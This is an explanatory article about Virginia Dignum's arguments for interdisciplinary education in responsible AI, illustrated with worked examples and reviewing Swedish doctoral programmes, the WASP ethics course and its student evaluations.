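# Virginia Dignum on education for responsible AI and interdisciplinary training

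## Responsible AI and the case for broader engineering training, 2018 to 2020

Virginia Dignum is a Portuguese-born computer scientist and professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden. Since 2018 she has argued that AI has become too broad for computer science alone and that university teaching should change to reflect this. She thinks engineers need some ethics, social science and law, and that law and humanities students need to learn about AI.

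She came to this position after working in AI herself. She became interested in AI as a student in the 1980s, and her first job was developing an AI system, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Leading the way for ethical AI*. The publisher's note on her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says she worked for twelve years in consultancy and system development before earning a doctorate at Utrecht University in 2004 and joining Delft University of Technology. She specialised in multi-agent systems, in which many programs act with some independence and have to coordinate with one another and with people.

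In October 2018 Dignum moved to Umeå as one of the first professors recruited by WASP, a large, privately funded Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems. By then she sat on the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG). In Umeå University's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* (2018), she described AI as "by definition multi-disciplinary". She had made the same point in September at the NEXT Conference, where, according to its liveblog *Virginia Dignum*, she also said that the word "ethics" had been absent from the field for her thirty years in it. If she was right, most people teaching AI in 2018 had no ethics in their own training.

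### What Dignum means by responsible AI

For Dignum, responsible AI is something people do, and in the book she describes it as "being responsible for the power that AI brings". An AI system is a tool built for a purpose, so it cannot be responsible itself. Designers may fail to predict how a system will behave, but a chain of responsibility must still link its behaviour to people who can answer for it. She gives the example of a refused mortgage, where the responsible party might be the algorithm's developer, the supplier of the data, the legislator who authorised the software, or the bank employee who accepted its output. She acknowledges that dividing responsibility among them is not simple.

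Yorke-Smith (2020), a computer scientist at Delft who reviewed the book, notes that Dignum concedes the term "responsible AI" is a container for many different opinions and topics. He also quotes her distinction between ethics, which can stop at observing what happens, and responsibility, which means acting with legal, economic and cultural concerns in mind as well as ethical ones.

People who must answer for a system need to be able to see how it affects others. Dignum compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie, where the result also depends on the ingredients and the cook. A developer who downloads a free set of training data has made a choice with social effects, even if no one taught the developer to notice them. She therefore calls training in the societal, ethical and legal impact of AI "essential" for researchers and developers, and says that everybody should have access to education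 about AI.

The HLEG's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which appeared in April 2019, approach the matter from the side of the system. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system and can step in;
- technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably, resists attack and fails without doing great harm;
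- privacy and data governance: its operators protect personal data and control its quality and use;
- transparency: people can trace and explain its decisions, and know that they are dealing with AI;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all;
- societal and environmental well-being: its makers consider its effects on society and nature;
- accountability: somebody answers for the outcomes, and those affected can seek redress.

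These standards apply to AI systems rather than to teaching. But the group later turned them into a self-assessment checklist, which the European Commission offers to developers and deployers of AI, and an engineer with a purely technical degree would struggle to fill in much of it. The HLEG addressed education separately in its policy recommendations of June 2019. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a notice from ALLAI, the Dutch alliance that Dignum co-founded, lists "Skills & Education for AI" as one of the areas.

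### Three words for crossing disciplines

Dignum alternates between three terms for work that crosses disciplines. In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines address one problem and each keeps its own methods. In interdisciplinary work, they combine their methods and concepts. She uses "transdisciplinary" to mean able to work in several intellectual frameworks beyond those of single disciplines.

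This choice matters a great deal when designing a degree. An engineering course becomes multidisciplinary when a law lecturer gives four guest lectures. If law students and engineers work out together what error rate a court should tolerate, the work is interdisciplinary. A transdisciplinary degree would have to produce graduates who can handle both the legal and the technical parts of that problem themselves, which is much harder to achieve in three or four years.

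In her 2019 book, Dignum calls AI transdisciplinary because it requires contributions from the social sciences, law, economics, the cognitive sciences and the humanities. By the definitions above, that only makes it multidisciplinary. Dignum, Casey and colleagues (2023) are stricter in *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines*, where they hold that each project beyond disciplines must create its own methodology from the practices of all the disciplines involved.

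### "AI is multidisciplinary"

Dignum (2019) gives her fullest early statement of what she wants taught in *AI is multidisciplinary*, a four-page article in *AI Matters*, a newsletter for AI researchers. She says that technology alone cannot answer questions such as what counts as a fair decision or how to balance individual against collective interests. She sees education as part of the remedy and complains that most AI and robotics curricula worldwide produce engineers with too narrow a view of their task.

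Dignum cites no survey to support her use of "most". The closest figure comes from Baker's *The way we teach STEM is out of date*, an opinion article that the World Economic Forum published in December 2018. It reports on a crowd-sourced database of more than 200 university syllabi on technology ethics, collected by Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado. Computer science faculty taught only a quarter of the courses, and most were in departments such as law, philosophy and communications. This fits Dignum's complaint but doesn't prove it, because a crowd-sourced list is not a representative sample and cannot show how many engineering students took such a course. *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* (2025) still makes a similar objection to the "disciplinary silos" of traditional engineering education.

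Even if a fair decision is partly a legal and moral matter, it also doesn't follow that engineers need broader training. A company could hire a lawyer and a sociologist and leave its engineers to technical work. Dignum wants mixed teams too, and Dignum (2022), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a keynote paper that shares its main title with the book, asks for AI professionals who know philosophy, social science, law and economics. The better reply to the objection, which becomes clear when her proposals are applied to a specific case, is that engineers make many of the important decisions during ordinary technical work, when no lawyer is in the room.

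Dignum proposes six additions to engineering education. She credits them to her chapter "Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence" in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), so the article and the chapter count as one proposal. She describes the additions abstractly and gives no worked case. This section illustrates them with its own example, in which a welfare agency buys software that flags benefit claims for fraud checks.

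The first item on the list is socio-technical analysis, the study of how AI applications spread through systems of people, organisations and rules, and of how people and software agents interact. A student would map everything around the fraud score, including the registers that supply its data, the caseworker who reads it, the claimant and the appeals office. The harm from a wrong flag depends heavily on things outside the code, such as whether the agency stops payment while it investigates and whether the flag makes the caseworker more suspicious of an ordinary file.

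Next she asks for reflection on decentralised, self-organising learning systems and their wider effects. Suppose two districts have 1,000 claims each, and 5 per cent of the claims in both are fraudulent. Last year the agency happened to check 400 claims in district A, where it found 20 frauds, and 100 in district B, where it found 5. If the software now divides 500 checks in proportion to the frauds found, it will again send 400 to A and 100 to B, and will do so every year, although nobody decided to treat A as the dishonest district. A student would learn to look for such loops and to notice that the number of frauds per check is the same in both districts.

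The third addition pairs step-by-step design with the unforeseen effects, good and bad, that single decisions can have on a whole system, and through it on human rights, democracy and education. Suppose the agency handles 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software catches 800 of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claims, which is 4,950 people, so about 86 per cent of those it flags are honest. A developer then changes one number in the code, loosening the threshold to catch another 100 frauds, and the error rate on honest claims rises to 10 per cent. That adds 4,950 more honest people, or roughly fifty for each extra fraud caught. A student would learn to try the change on a small pilot first, and to consider what it would mean to leave fifty households without income. Arithmetic cannot settle whether the trade-off is fair, which illustrates Dignum's premise.

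Inclusion and diversity in design come fourth, including how they affect both the process and its results. Claimants with irregular hours report a different income every month, and names from another alphabet may be spelled differently in two registers. The software could flag both as signs of fraud. A team that includes such claimants, or at least consults them, might catch the mistake before launch. Students would also learn to compare error rates between groups after launch.

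The fifth is governance and norms, which covers who has which powers and duties, and how people see health, safety, risk, explanation and accountability. The student would have to settle who may stop a payment, whether the letter to the claimant gives a reason that the claimant can contest, and who must answer for a wrong flag. These are also design decisions, because an agency cannot explain a score unless the software records what went into it.

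Last, she adds the societal, legal and economic models that underlie the system. The training data may not distinguish fraud from an honest mistake on a form, even where the law does. A supplier whose fee depends on the money recovered has a reason to flag more people. The project also assumes that the agency's problem is people who claim too much, though the agency could use much the same data to find people who are entitled to help and never apply. A student who had learned to question the model might at least raise that possibility.

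Worked through like this, the list is more convincing than its abstract wording suggests, and the threshold example answers the objection about division of labour. But several items overlap, most obviously governance and legal models. The phrases about "distributed learning entities" and self-organisation reflect Dignum's own research field, and a philosopher or a lawyer would probably have chosen a different six. She does not say how many hours the material should take, how a teacher would examine it, or what to drop from an already full engineering degree.

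### Law, the humanities and the question of women students

Dignum also wants humanities and social science curricula to include the theory and practice of AI. Law degrees, for example, should prepare experts to deal with legal and regulatory issues around AI. She gives this only two sentences, but it follows from her idea of a chain of responsibility, which includes judges, regulators and officials. In the welfare case, a claimant's lawyer who doesn't know what a false positive is will not think to ask how many honest people the software flags. As an institutional response, the article announces WASP-HS, a parallel Swedish research programme for the humanities and social sciences with a national graduate school.

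Dignum suggests that broader engineering degrees could also attract more women to AI once the curricula are known to be transdisciplinary, because female students have traditionally chosen humanities and social subjects over engineering. She cites no study for this. The 2022 keynote paper calls for diversity of gender, culture and ethnicity in AI research and development, but it gives no enrolment figures either.

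The expectation that broader AI degrees will attract more women is reasonable but could easily prove wrong. School-leavers would have to hear about the change before they apply, and a subject's reputation changes slowly. A degree that keeps the same entrance requirements in mathematics will also attract much the same applicants, whatever it teaches later. The claim is a guess without figures comparing the share of women among applicants before and after a university broadened its AI degree, alongside the same figures for a similar degree that did not change.

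### New courses or existing ones

Dignum leaves open whether engineering schools should borrow courses that other departments already teach or write new ones. A year earlier, Mitchell Baker of the Mozilla Foundation had argued that adding existing humanities or social science courses to a technical degree is not enough. She said technologists need an entirely new curriculum, with a shared vocabulary and frameworks for thinking about the large-scale effects of their work. She also had doubts about stand-alone ethics courses and preferred to build ethics into everyday technical practice. For that purpose, Mozilla and three philanthropic funders had just launched the Responsible CS Challenge, a two-year competition for American computer science professors.

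Dignum's six additions are closer to Baker's position than her general language is. No philosophy department has a ready-made course on feedback in learning systems or the effects of a threshold, and teaching either would require someone who understands the software. But a university could equally answer her call to "include" new subjects by adding a law module and nothing else. Baker is also franker about the evidence. She says such reforms will mean little until people know which teaching tools work best, and she asks for continued experiment. In her article, Dignum does not discuss how to tell whether broader training changes what engineers build.

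Her book might have filled some of that gap, since its publisher offers it to undergraduates on both technical and non-technical courses. Yorke-Smith says its last chapter touches on the future of education, but he finds no details of how people are to act on the book's principles and wishes it had included a set of case studies. A lecturer teaching from it in 2020 would have had to supply the cases. Dignum returned to the subject at greater length in *The role and challenges of education for responsible AI*, published in January 2021.

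## The 2021 article on the role and challenges of education

Dignum submitted *The role and challenges of education for responsible AI* in March 2020. The London Review of Education published it in January 2021 in *AI and the Human in Education*, a special feature of eight articles and an editorial. Dignum had addressed AI researchers about their own courses in 2019, but this twelve-page article was for people who study schools and universities, many of whom had little reason to know how AI works.

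Dignum wrote the article well before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Classroom AI at that time chose exercises for pupils or monitored them, but did not write their essays. She revisited the article in light of chatbots in a later podcast episode, *Responsible AI and the future of education*.

The article discusses both how schools can use AI, for example to teach French or mark homework, and how they can prepare pupils for a society that uses AI widely. A school can do either without the other, since it can buy an AI mathematics tutor that none of its staff or pupils understand, or teach probability and bias with pencil and paper. Governments have been more interested in preparing pupils for AI. Schiff, in *Education for AI, not AI for education*, analysed 24 national AI strategies and found that they largely left out the use of AI in education.

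### AI in the classroom

Dignum's examples of AI in education are virtual assistants that personalise teaching and systems that track students or teachers. She notes that discussions of their benefits often also cover privacy and well-being.

In another article in the special feature, *The use of AI in education*, Reiss (2021) describes how such systems work. The Chinese company Squirrel, whose pupils met no human teachers, divides middle-school mathematics into many small "knowledge points" and maps how they build on one another. A pupil starts with a short diagnostic test. If she answers an early question correctly, the software treats related points as known and skips them. Within ten questions it produces a rough study plan, which it revises as she works.

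Personalisation of this kind is already a form of tracking. The software can skip what a pupil knows only because it keeps a record of her answers, and a school or an exam board could use the same record to see how often she hesitated. Reiss cites a warning by Sandra Leaton Gray, one of the special feature's two editors, that publishers of online textbooks already have data on how long students spend on each page. He also describes cameras in some Chinese high schools that classify every student, moment by moment, as happy, sad, angry or one of four other states. The growing data on pupils may expose their teachers to much the same observation.

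Privacy and well-being can also conflict. Some English schools use an AI tool that is meant to predict self-harm, drug abuse and eating disorders, and Reiss reports a claim that it has already reduced self-harm. If that is right, the tool protects pupils' well-being by looking closely into their private lives. A school has to decide how much of pupils' privacy to give up and who may see the results.

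Reiss is still fairly hopeful. He expects AI to complement teachers, provided learning stays social. He thinks the benefits may come first to pupils with special educational needs, who make up about 15 per cent of pupils in England. Leaton Gray and Kucirkova (2021), in *AI and the human in education*, the editorial to the special feature, emphasise human relationships more. They point out that a teacher judges another person's mood and background hundreds of times in a working day. They want schools to use any time that automation saves to develop human qualities such as altruism and vocation.

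Dignum is more concerned with who is responsible for the software. She later turned this question into an exercise for teachers. In the slides *Guiding Responsible AI*, Dignum (2025) asks them to consider whether a classroom system supports all learners equitably and who gets to decide about it. She says the exercise needs no technical knowledge, which is reasonable for the question of who decides. But a teacher who wants to know whether a marking program is fair to second-language pupils will need its error rates for that group and the knowledge to interpret them.

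Reiss expects good software for teaching literature to be harder to devise than software for teaching physics, and he fears that AI teaching will concentrate on a narrow set of skills. This worry connects the two subjects of Dignum's article, because if schools buy whatever is easiest to build, AI in the classroom could work against the broader education that she wants.

### From responsible AI to educational reform

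According to Leaton Gray and Kucirkova's editorial, Dignum begins her argument with four ways in which people have viewed AI: as a computational technology, as a step in digital transformation, as a field of scientific research, and as a mysterious autonomous entity with something like magical powers. These views would lead to quite different kinds of education. People who see AI as a computational technology will want more programming courses, those who see it as a step in digital transformation will want to retrain office staff, and those who see it as a research field will want to train doctoral students. The magical view is the least useful to a teacher because it leaves pupils with little to do except admire or fear AI.

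Dignum instead understands AI as a socio-technical system. If a university uses software to predict which first-year students will drop out, the system also includes the tutor who receives the list of names, the letter sent to each student, and any rule about what happens if a student ignores it.

Such a system should rest on three principles, which Dignum abbreviates to ART. Accountability requires the university to explain and justify to a student why her name is on the list. Responsibility is the chain Dignum described in her 2019 book, which here runs from the developer to the tutor. Transparency covers the data and the procedures as well as the algorithm. Dignum adds that effective governance and regulation must support all three.

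Dignum argues that traditional education systems need reform because AI is transforming society. The editors describe her proposal as a digital education that goes beyond the rhetoric of revolution and promotes trust, "enlightened engagement", creativity and collaboration. These abilities are as relevant to citizens as to engineers, and the term "education systems" is broad enough to include primary schools. But the term is too broad for planning, because a teacher of ten-year-olds and a professor of engineering could both agree with the whole proposal and still not know which part of the work was theirs.

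The editors believe that her approach would avoid many of the problems that Dimitris Parapadakis describes in the same special feature. He examined ten years of the National Student Survey, in which British students rate their universities, and found that people ignore useful patterns in the data in favour of ones that are easier to understand, partly because they lack knowledge of the subject and tend to see connections that do not exist. His findings are a good reason to teach people how to read data, but a weaker one to teach them law or philosophy.

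The need for regulation supports the case for teaching people at least the basics of AI, because somebody has to notice when an organisation breaks the rules and somebody has to decide the complaint. In a university, those people are lecturers, administrators and students. The ART principles also depend on their understanding, since an explanation is of little use to a student who cannot tell a good one from a bad one. The case for teaching more than the basics is less certain. If governments regulate AI well, most people might need no more training in it than they need in water treatment.

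Dignum presents these points as argument. In her abstract, she says she will discuss what a responsible vision for AI is and how it affects education. She mentions no course trial, survey or comparison of graduates, so readers will need other sources for evidence that reformed education would lead to better AI.

### Transdisciplinary students

In the 2021 article, Dignum asks for much more than basic understanding. As quoted by Aler Tubella, Mora-Cantallops and Nieves (2023) in *How to teach responsible AI in Higher Education*, she writes that future students need to be transdisciplinary, by which she means "to be proficient in a variety of intellectual frameworks beyond the disciplinary perspectives". She says that this is more than being multidisciplinary.

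In the 2021 article, the student has to master the various frameworks herself, whereas Dignum's 2023 paper with Casey and others is about research projects, whose members can share the work.

A few ethics lectures in an engineering degree would not achieve this. In the dropout example, suppose that 200 of 2,000 first-year students will leave. The software flags 300, of whom 120 do leave. A statistician would be fairly pleased, since 40 per cent of the flagged students leave, compared with 10 per cent of all students. An engineer who had attended the ethics lectures might object that 180 students will get a discouraging letter by mistake, or ask whether the students agreed to this use of their data. Both objections are good, but the engineer would probably leave them for someone else to solve after the software is finished.

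An experienced tutor would find a different fault, which is that the university has built a tool to predict who will leave when it needs to know whom a phone call would help. Some of the 120 have accepted a job and will leave whatever the university does. Other students, whom the software rates as fairly safe, would stay if somebody rang them.

That is a different statistical problem that needs different data. The university would have to ring some students at random, leave others alone and compare how many stay. A lawyer or a philosopher might then ask whether the university may withhold help from some students to learn who benefits. Someone proficient in all of these frameworks could see at the start that the tutor's question changes the mathematics, which in turn raises another ethical question. This is the best case for Dignum's demand, because knowledge from outside engineering changes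 what the engineer builds.

It is less clear whether a university can produce such people. Aler Tubella and colleagues conclude that current curricula do not cover the abilities that Dignum's sentence requires. Even a degree designed for the purpose may not succeed. *Finding spaces for humility and different perspectives in engineering community engagement* (2021), published by the European Society for Engineering Education (SEFI), contains a teacher's account of a transdisciplinary master's in sustainable engineering management for international development. Its staff wanted engineers and social scientists to respect each other's ways of working and to adopt tools from different disciplines. After four years, the teacher writes, this ideal "remains elusive". This is only one programme, in a different field, but its students had chosen a transdisciplinary degree and its teachers were trying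 to provide one, which is a better starting point than most engineering faculties have.

### Mixed teams or broader engineers

This larger demand is more open to the objection that a company could simply hire a lawyer and a sociologist, just as a hospital employs anaesthetists instead of training every surgeon as one.

The dropout example favours teams less clearly than it might seem to. A tutor found the fault, and universities have plenty of tutors, but somebody had to invite her to the meeting, and somebody had to realise that her complaint about wasted phone calls meant building a new model. If the engineers had thought she was complaining about the wording of the letter, they would have changed that instead.

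*What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) has some evidence on this kind of translation. The researchers interviewed people who work in responsible AI, who named the ability to work across disciplinary boundaries as their most important asset. They often had to translate concepts between fields such as statistics and law. The researchers advise team leaders to hire people with this ability and suggest that universities have students work with peers from other subjects, as healthcare courses do. Many interviewees had reached their jobs by interdisciplinary routes, so they may overrate their own background. The interviews are also better evidence that a team needs a translator than that every member has to be one.

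Dignum's best reply is still the chain of responsibility, since even an engineer with a lawyer on her team has to know when to ask for advice. That justifies expecting all engineers, at a minimum, to know what kinds of harm their ordinary technical choices can cause and to be able to explain those choices to a specialist, but it doesn't justify expecting everyone to be proficient in several intellectual frameworks.

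Later work on computing education mostly supports something like this minimum. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a workshop report, treats ethics as a foundational skill. The workshop's participants want graduates to recognise the limits of their discipline and to work with people who have the knowledge they lack. They also want teachers to assess these skills explicitly instead of assuming group projects will produce them. Aler Tubella and colleagues similarly accept that students in different disciplines need not reach the same learning outcomes.

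*Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* argues for broader training for individual engineers, drawing on the personal reflections of students, educators and people in industry. Such reflections can show that engineers felt they lacked broader training, but not that this made the systems they built worse.

### The cost in technical depth

A three-year Swedish bachelor's degree has 180 credits, 60 for each year of full-time study. If a university gives 30 of them to law, ethics and social science, it has to drop a full term of other courses, perhaps four of 7.5 credits each. Its graduates would still be far from proficient in law, since a Swedish law degree takes four and a half years.

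The technical courses dropped to make room for broader training could also matter for responsible AI. Technical robustness is one of the seven requirements in the European expert group's guidelines, and an engineer who has studied less security or testing will find it harder to achieve. Unfair error rates are hard to detect without a good grasp of statistics. In the dropout case, an engineer who had never learned how to design an experiment could agree with everything the tutor said and still build the wrong model. Replacing these subjects with broader training might leave engineers less able to prevent harm, even if it made them better at discussing it.

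A university can teach social questions with few extra credits by including them in technical courses. A statistics lecturer could use the dropout data to teach experimental design, and ask in the same assignment whether it is acceptable to leave some students without a phone call. The lecturer would need to be able to mark both parts of the answer.

HiPEAC, a European computing network, recommends in its vision for 2023–24 that education produce "T-shaped professionals". The term usually means people with deep knowledge of one field and enough knowledge of others to collaborate. Such people would suit Dignum's chain of responsibility well, but her transdisciplinary student would need some depth in the other fields too.

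If generative AI tools do more of the coding, universities could cut some programming practice and use the hours for other subjects. But the participants in the 2026 workshop also want graduates who can reason about failure modes and how systems behave under stress. That requires technical knowledge too, and teaching it may take up much of the time saved.

Asking different things of different students is probably more practical. All engineers could learn enough to notice a problem and explain it to a specialist, mostly within their existing courses. A smaller number could take an interdisciplinary master's degree or doctorate and become the translators whom the practitioners describe. Most engineers would then lose little technical depth, and the students expected to become transdisciplinary would have several more years to do so.

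## Courses and doctoral programmes, 2019 to 2025

When Dignum's 2021 article appeared, Sweden already had doctoral training for both groups she wanted to reach. WASP-HS taught humanities and social science students about AI, and WASP required its technical students to take a short course on ethics, law and society. A European project, Trustworthy AI, was meanwhile looking for ways to bring the same subjects into ordinary degrees. Dignum directed WASP-HS and helped run the WASP course, but her links with the European project were indirect.

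### WASP-HS and its graduate school

Two Wallenberg foundations launched WASP-HS in June 2019 with up to SEK 660 million over ten years, compared with the SEK 3 billion already committed to WASP. They planned at least ten new research teams, twelve visiting professors and a graduate school with up to 70 doctoral students. Umeå University (2019), the programme's host, announced Dignum as research director and called her one of the main reasons for basing it there.

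The idea of such a programme predated her appointment. According to the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS*, the funders were already discussing the human and social side of AI when they decided to launch WASP, which later brought Dignum to Sweden. She shared the leadership with Kerstin Sahlin, an organisational researcher who chaired the programme, and Christian Balkenius of Lund University, who directed the graduate school.

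The school opened in September 2020 with a two-day online meeting of 35 doctoral students. Hansson (2020) reports in *Graduate school a future of groundbreaking research in AI* that the students then took two courses, which introduced intelligence from a human and an engineering perspective. Balkenius wanted to give them common ground for their research. This is close to Dignum's proposal that humanities students should learn the theory and practice of AI, but Hansson does not credit the courses to her. The two parallel courses are also multidisciplinary rather than interdisciplinary, because students have to work out for themselves how the courses fit together.

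Later activities were more practical. In August 2022, 55 of the students spent a week at Lund learning what social robots can and cannot do, according to Lund University's *WASP-HS Graduate School learn about social robots at LUCS* (2022). In June 2025, WASP-HS students joined WASP's technical students for a summer school on resilience and regulation, where both groups presented their research and took part in interdisciplinary workshops (WASP, 2025). Such activities can give students some of the training that Dignum asks for, for example if a lawyer sees a robot fail or has to explain a regulation to the person programming one.

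The school has also begun to produce graduates, and Linköping University's seminar announcement *AI & Society 3* lists six new PhDs. Zhicheng He compared laws on health data, Elinor Särner studied how people and AI cooperate in complex planning, and Alicja Ostrowska looked at how AI is changing science at NASA. Kristina Popova's talk asked who takes responsibility for developing technology worth building, a question close to Dignum's own. The topics are what one would hope for from such a school, but thesis titles can't show whether the graduates could debate technical details, such as error rates, with engineers.

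Dignum no longer directs the programme. Lund University's *Management Team WASP-HS, appointed member 2019-2024* lists her as chair of the management team, and by March 2025 Umeå University's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program* listed the sociologist Christofer Edling as director, so she probably left the post in 2024. The programme has grown well beyond the original plan, and the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation now gives its budget as SEK 765 million for 2019 to 2031, with about 100 doctoral students.

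### The compulsory WASP course

WASP trains far more people. Its *Graduate School* lists 509 active doctoral students and 262 who had graduated by May 2026. Students who joined after mid-2021 must take WASP courses worth 27 higher-education credits (hp). Only the 3 hp course on ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI and autonomous systems is compulsory for all of them, so they can finish without taking a course on deep learning.

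Even so, 3 hp is two weeks of full-time study and only about 11 per cent of the WASP requirement. It is a smaller share of a student's whole doctoral coursework, since the home university requires other courses too.

WASP's *Courses* describes the content in terms familiar from Dignum's work. Students discuss who is accountable at each decision point in developing and deploying a system, learn socio-technical approaches to governing it, and apply them to a simulated design problem. The aims in the syllabus, WASP's *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of AI and AS* (2024), are for students to identify the challenges, understand the law and analyse decisions made during a system's life. WASP's 2021 draft syllabus had the same aims.

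Dignum signed the evaluation of the spring 2023 course, Theodorou, Jiang and Dignum's *Course Report* (2023). WASP asks the examiner and the teachers to write these evaluations, possibly with others, so she almost certainly helped run the course. Her signature and the shared vocabulary are the best documentary evidence that her ideas reached a Swedish classroom. They do not prove that she designed the course, because many other people who work on AI ethics also talk about accountability and socio-technical systems.

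In 2023 the teachers held the course in person for the first time and mixed WASP and WASP-HS students. Students gave it 3.3 out of 5 overall, with 3.36 for the ethics part and 3.27 for a case study called "Olympians". The legal part got 2.85. Some students complained that it took too long and focused too much on the EU, and the material was completely new to many. The teachers attributed this to the unsettled state of AI regulation at the time and the need to explain basic law first. They planned to rework the lectures with the WASP-HS staff who handled the legal part.

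A year later, according to Khairova's *Course Report* on spring 2024, the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, were among the things students most appreciated. The AI Act had become much clearer by then, which may have helped as much as any change in the teaching. Khairova gives no separate rating for law, so the praise may come from only a few students. Other students asked for more pressing ethical issues and for methods of building ethical systems by design, and several wanted desks.

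By 2025 the course had become a two-day winter school in Umeå. According to Khairova's *Course Report* (2026), 75 per cent of respondents rated this format 4 or 5, though some found Umeå remote and would have preferred to study online. Some found the critical perspectives on AI refreshing. Others thought a link with the Lemur project had shifted attention from ethics to AI itself, which was of little use to students who did not work on AI. Khairova answers that the course is about the effects of AI. This is true, but a compulsory course also has to be useful to students who do not research AI.

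Khairova is the only author of the 2024 and 2025 evaluations, so Dignum's documented part in the course is limited to 2023.

### Ratings and competence

For comparison, De Raedt and Zachariah (2025), in *Course Report*, evaluated WASP's technical course on AI and machine learning.

| Course | Registered | Replies | Overall rating | Passed, of those examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and law, 2023 | 77 | 33 (43%) | average 3.3 | 67 of 73 |
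| Ethics and law, 2024 | 92 | 24 (26%) | 58% gave 4 or 5 | 84 of 85 |
| Ethics and law, 2025 | 69 | 20 (29%) | 60% gave 4 or 5 | 69 of 69 |
| AI and machine learning, 2025 | 89 | 19 (21%) | average 3.68 | 77 of 79 |

Theodorou and colleagues left the entry for the number of replies in 2023 unfinished, as "33/tot (%)", which could mean 33 students or 33 per cent of them. The averages suggest 33 students. For the legal part, 94 points divided by 33 gives 2.85, and the other five averages are also possible with 33 replies. If a third of the class had replied, which is 25 or 26 students, some of the published averages would be impossible.

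Some of the later figures are less reliable. In the 2025 evaluation, Khairova writes that the share of students who enjoyed the course (a rating of 4 or 5) rose from 45 per cent to 60 per cent. In the 2024 evaluation, she had put the earlier figure at 33.7 per cent. That is impossible with 24 replies, since eight students would be 33.3 per cent and nine would be 37.5 per cent. Enjoyment probably rose, but by an unknown amount.

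She also says that 60 per cent of the 2025 students felt their time was well spent, but she includes the 15 per cent who gave a 3. Only 45 per cent gave a 4 or 5, compared with what appears to be 50 per cent the year before. The remaining 40 per cent gave a 1 or 2, which is a large share for a compulsory course.

Students rated the technical course 3.68 and the ethics and law course 3.3, but the two ratings are two years apart. Khairova gives no 2025 average for ethics and law, only percentages. From these, of 20 students, one gave a 1, two gave a 2, five must have given a 3, and twelve gave a 4 or 5, so the average lies between 3.4 and 4.0. The technical course's rating is in the middle of that range, so students may have liked the two courses equally well in 2025.

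The low response rate is a bigger problem than any misprint. In 2025, 12 of the 69 students are known to have rated the course highly, and 49 gave no answer. The true share of satisfied students could therefore be anywhere from 17 per cent, if all 49 disliked the course, to 88 per cent, if they all liked it. It is probably well inside those limits, but people who answer voluntary surveys may differ from those who don't.

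Even if every student had replied, the replies would measure satisfaction rather than competence. Students could enjoy every discussion without changing how they work, or be bored by a lecture on data protection and still remember two years later to ask whether they may use a hospital's records. The pass rate is a closer measure of competence. It rose from 92 to 100 per cent, but better teaching, an easier assignment or more lenient marking could each explain the rise.

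WASP could find out fairly easily. The course runs every year, so there are always students who have just finished it and others waiting to take it. Teachers could give both groups the same flawed system design, and someone who doesn't know which group is which could count the faults each finds. They could repeat the test a year later to see what the students had retained.

### The European Trustworthy AI project

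The European project had the same difficulty with assessment. The two-year project, funded by the EU's Erasmus+ programme, was meant to help university teachers in all disciplines use the expert group's 2019 guidelines. Umeå University developed a learning framework, and ALLAI, which Dignum co-founded, led the work on teaching materials.

The Trustworthy AI project's *Framework for Trustworthy AI education V1.0* (2021) credits Andrea Aler Tubella and Juan Carlos Nieves of Umeå and four other interviewers, but not Dignum, and its reference list omits her 2021 article. Aler Tubella and colleagues quoted that article in their 2023 study, which grew out of the framework, but only in the closing discussion. Dignum most clearly influenced the project through the guidelines and their seven requirements, which she wrote with 51 other experts.

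For the study, they reviewed 24 papers and interviewed 11 people who teach, run programmes or make policy in higher education. They did not use "AI" as a search term, so the papers are about teaching ethics in general. Only three are from computer science, while five are on nursing. The review is therefore more useful for understanding how universities teach ethics overall than how they teach it to engineers.

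Each interviewee described a course or programme, and six of the 11 chose one in computer science. Privacy and data governance was taught in 90 per cent of the cases, but accountability in only 40 per cent. The percentages for this question are all multiples of ten, so ten people probably answered it, which would mean nine courses covered privacy and four covered accountability. Privacy is the subject of a well-known law, the GDPR, and the interviewees often taught it as part of that law or of good data practice. Six of the 11 also ranked transparency as the least important requirement for their course, partly because some thought the other requirements covered it. Accountability and transparency are two of Dignum's three ART principles, so this small group evidently did not share her priorities.

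Most interviewees preferred to teach the requirements within existing courses and to start at school or in the first years of university. WASP instead runs a separate course for people who already have a technical degree. In 2023, students said one strength of the course was that it made them think about ethics in their own research for the first time. That is rather late for a doctoral student, which supports the interviewees' preference for starting earlier. WASP-ED, a later Swedish programme, is aimed at ordinary degrees, including those for doctors and teachers, according to Umeå University's *WASP-ED to make Swedish universities at the forefront of AI education*.

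### Three levels of skill

Aler Tubella and colleagues found few consistent ways to assess ethical skill. Teachers in the papers mostly relied on students' self-assessments or experts' impressions, without explicit criteria. The interviewees either did not assess ethical skill or included it in the mark for a programming project. The study recommends three learning outcomes for each requirement: appreciation, analysis and application.

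The courses differ on accountability, which few of them covered. Suppose a hospital uses software to sort referral letters by urgency. The software gives one patient's letter a low score, and she waits eleven weeks for a scan that finds cancer.

Appreciation means seeing where the requirement applies and what it means to different people. The patient wants a reason and perhaps compensation, the doctor wants to know whether she is liable for trusting the score, and the hospital needs to know whether the same thing has happened to others. A student at this level can list these concerns without knowing how the software works.

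Analysis means weighing ways to meet the requirement, including their legal and practical consequences. The hospital could keep a record of every score, but the record would contain sensitive health data. It could also ask a nurse to reread one in ten of the low-scoring letters. If 30,000 letters a year score low and two in every thousand are really urgent, the software misjudges 60 patients and the nurse finds about six of them. The hospital would learn how often the software fails, but about 54 patients would still be left waiting. A student should notice that this makes the hospital more accountable without making most of these patients safer.

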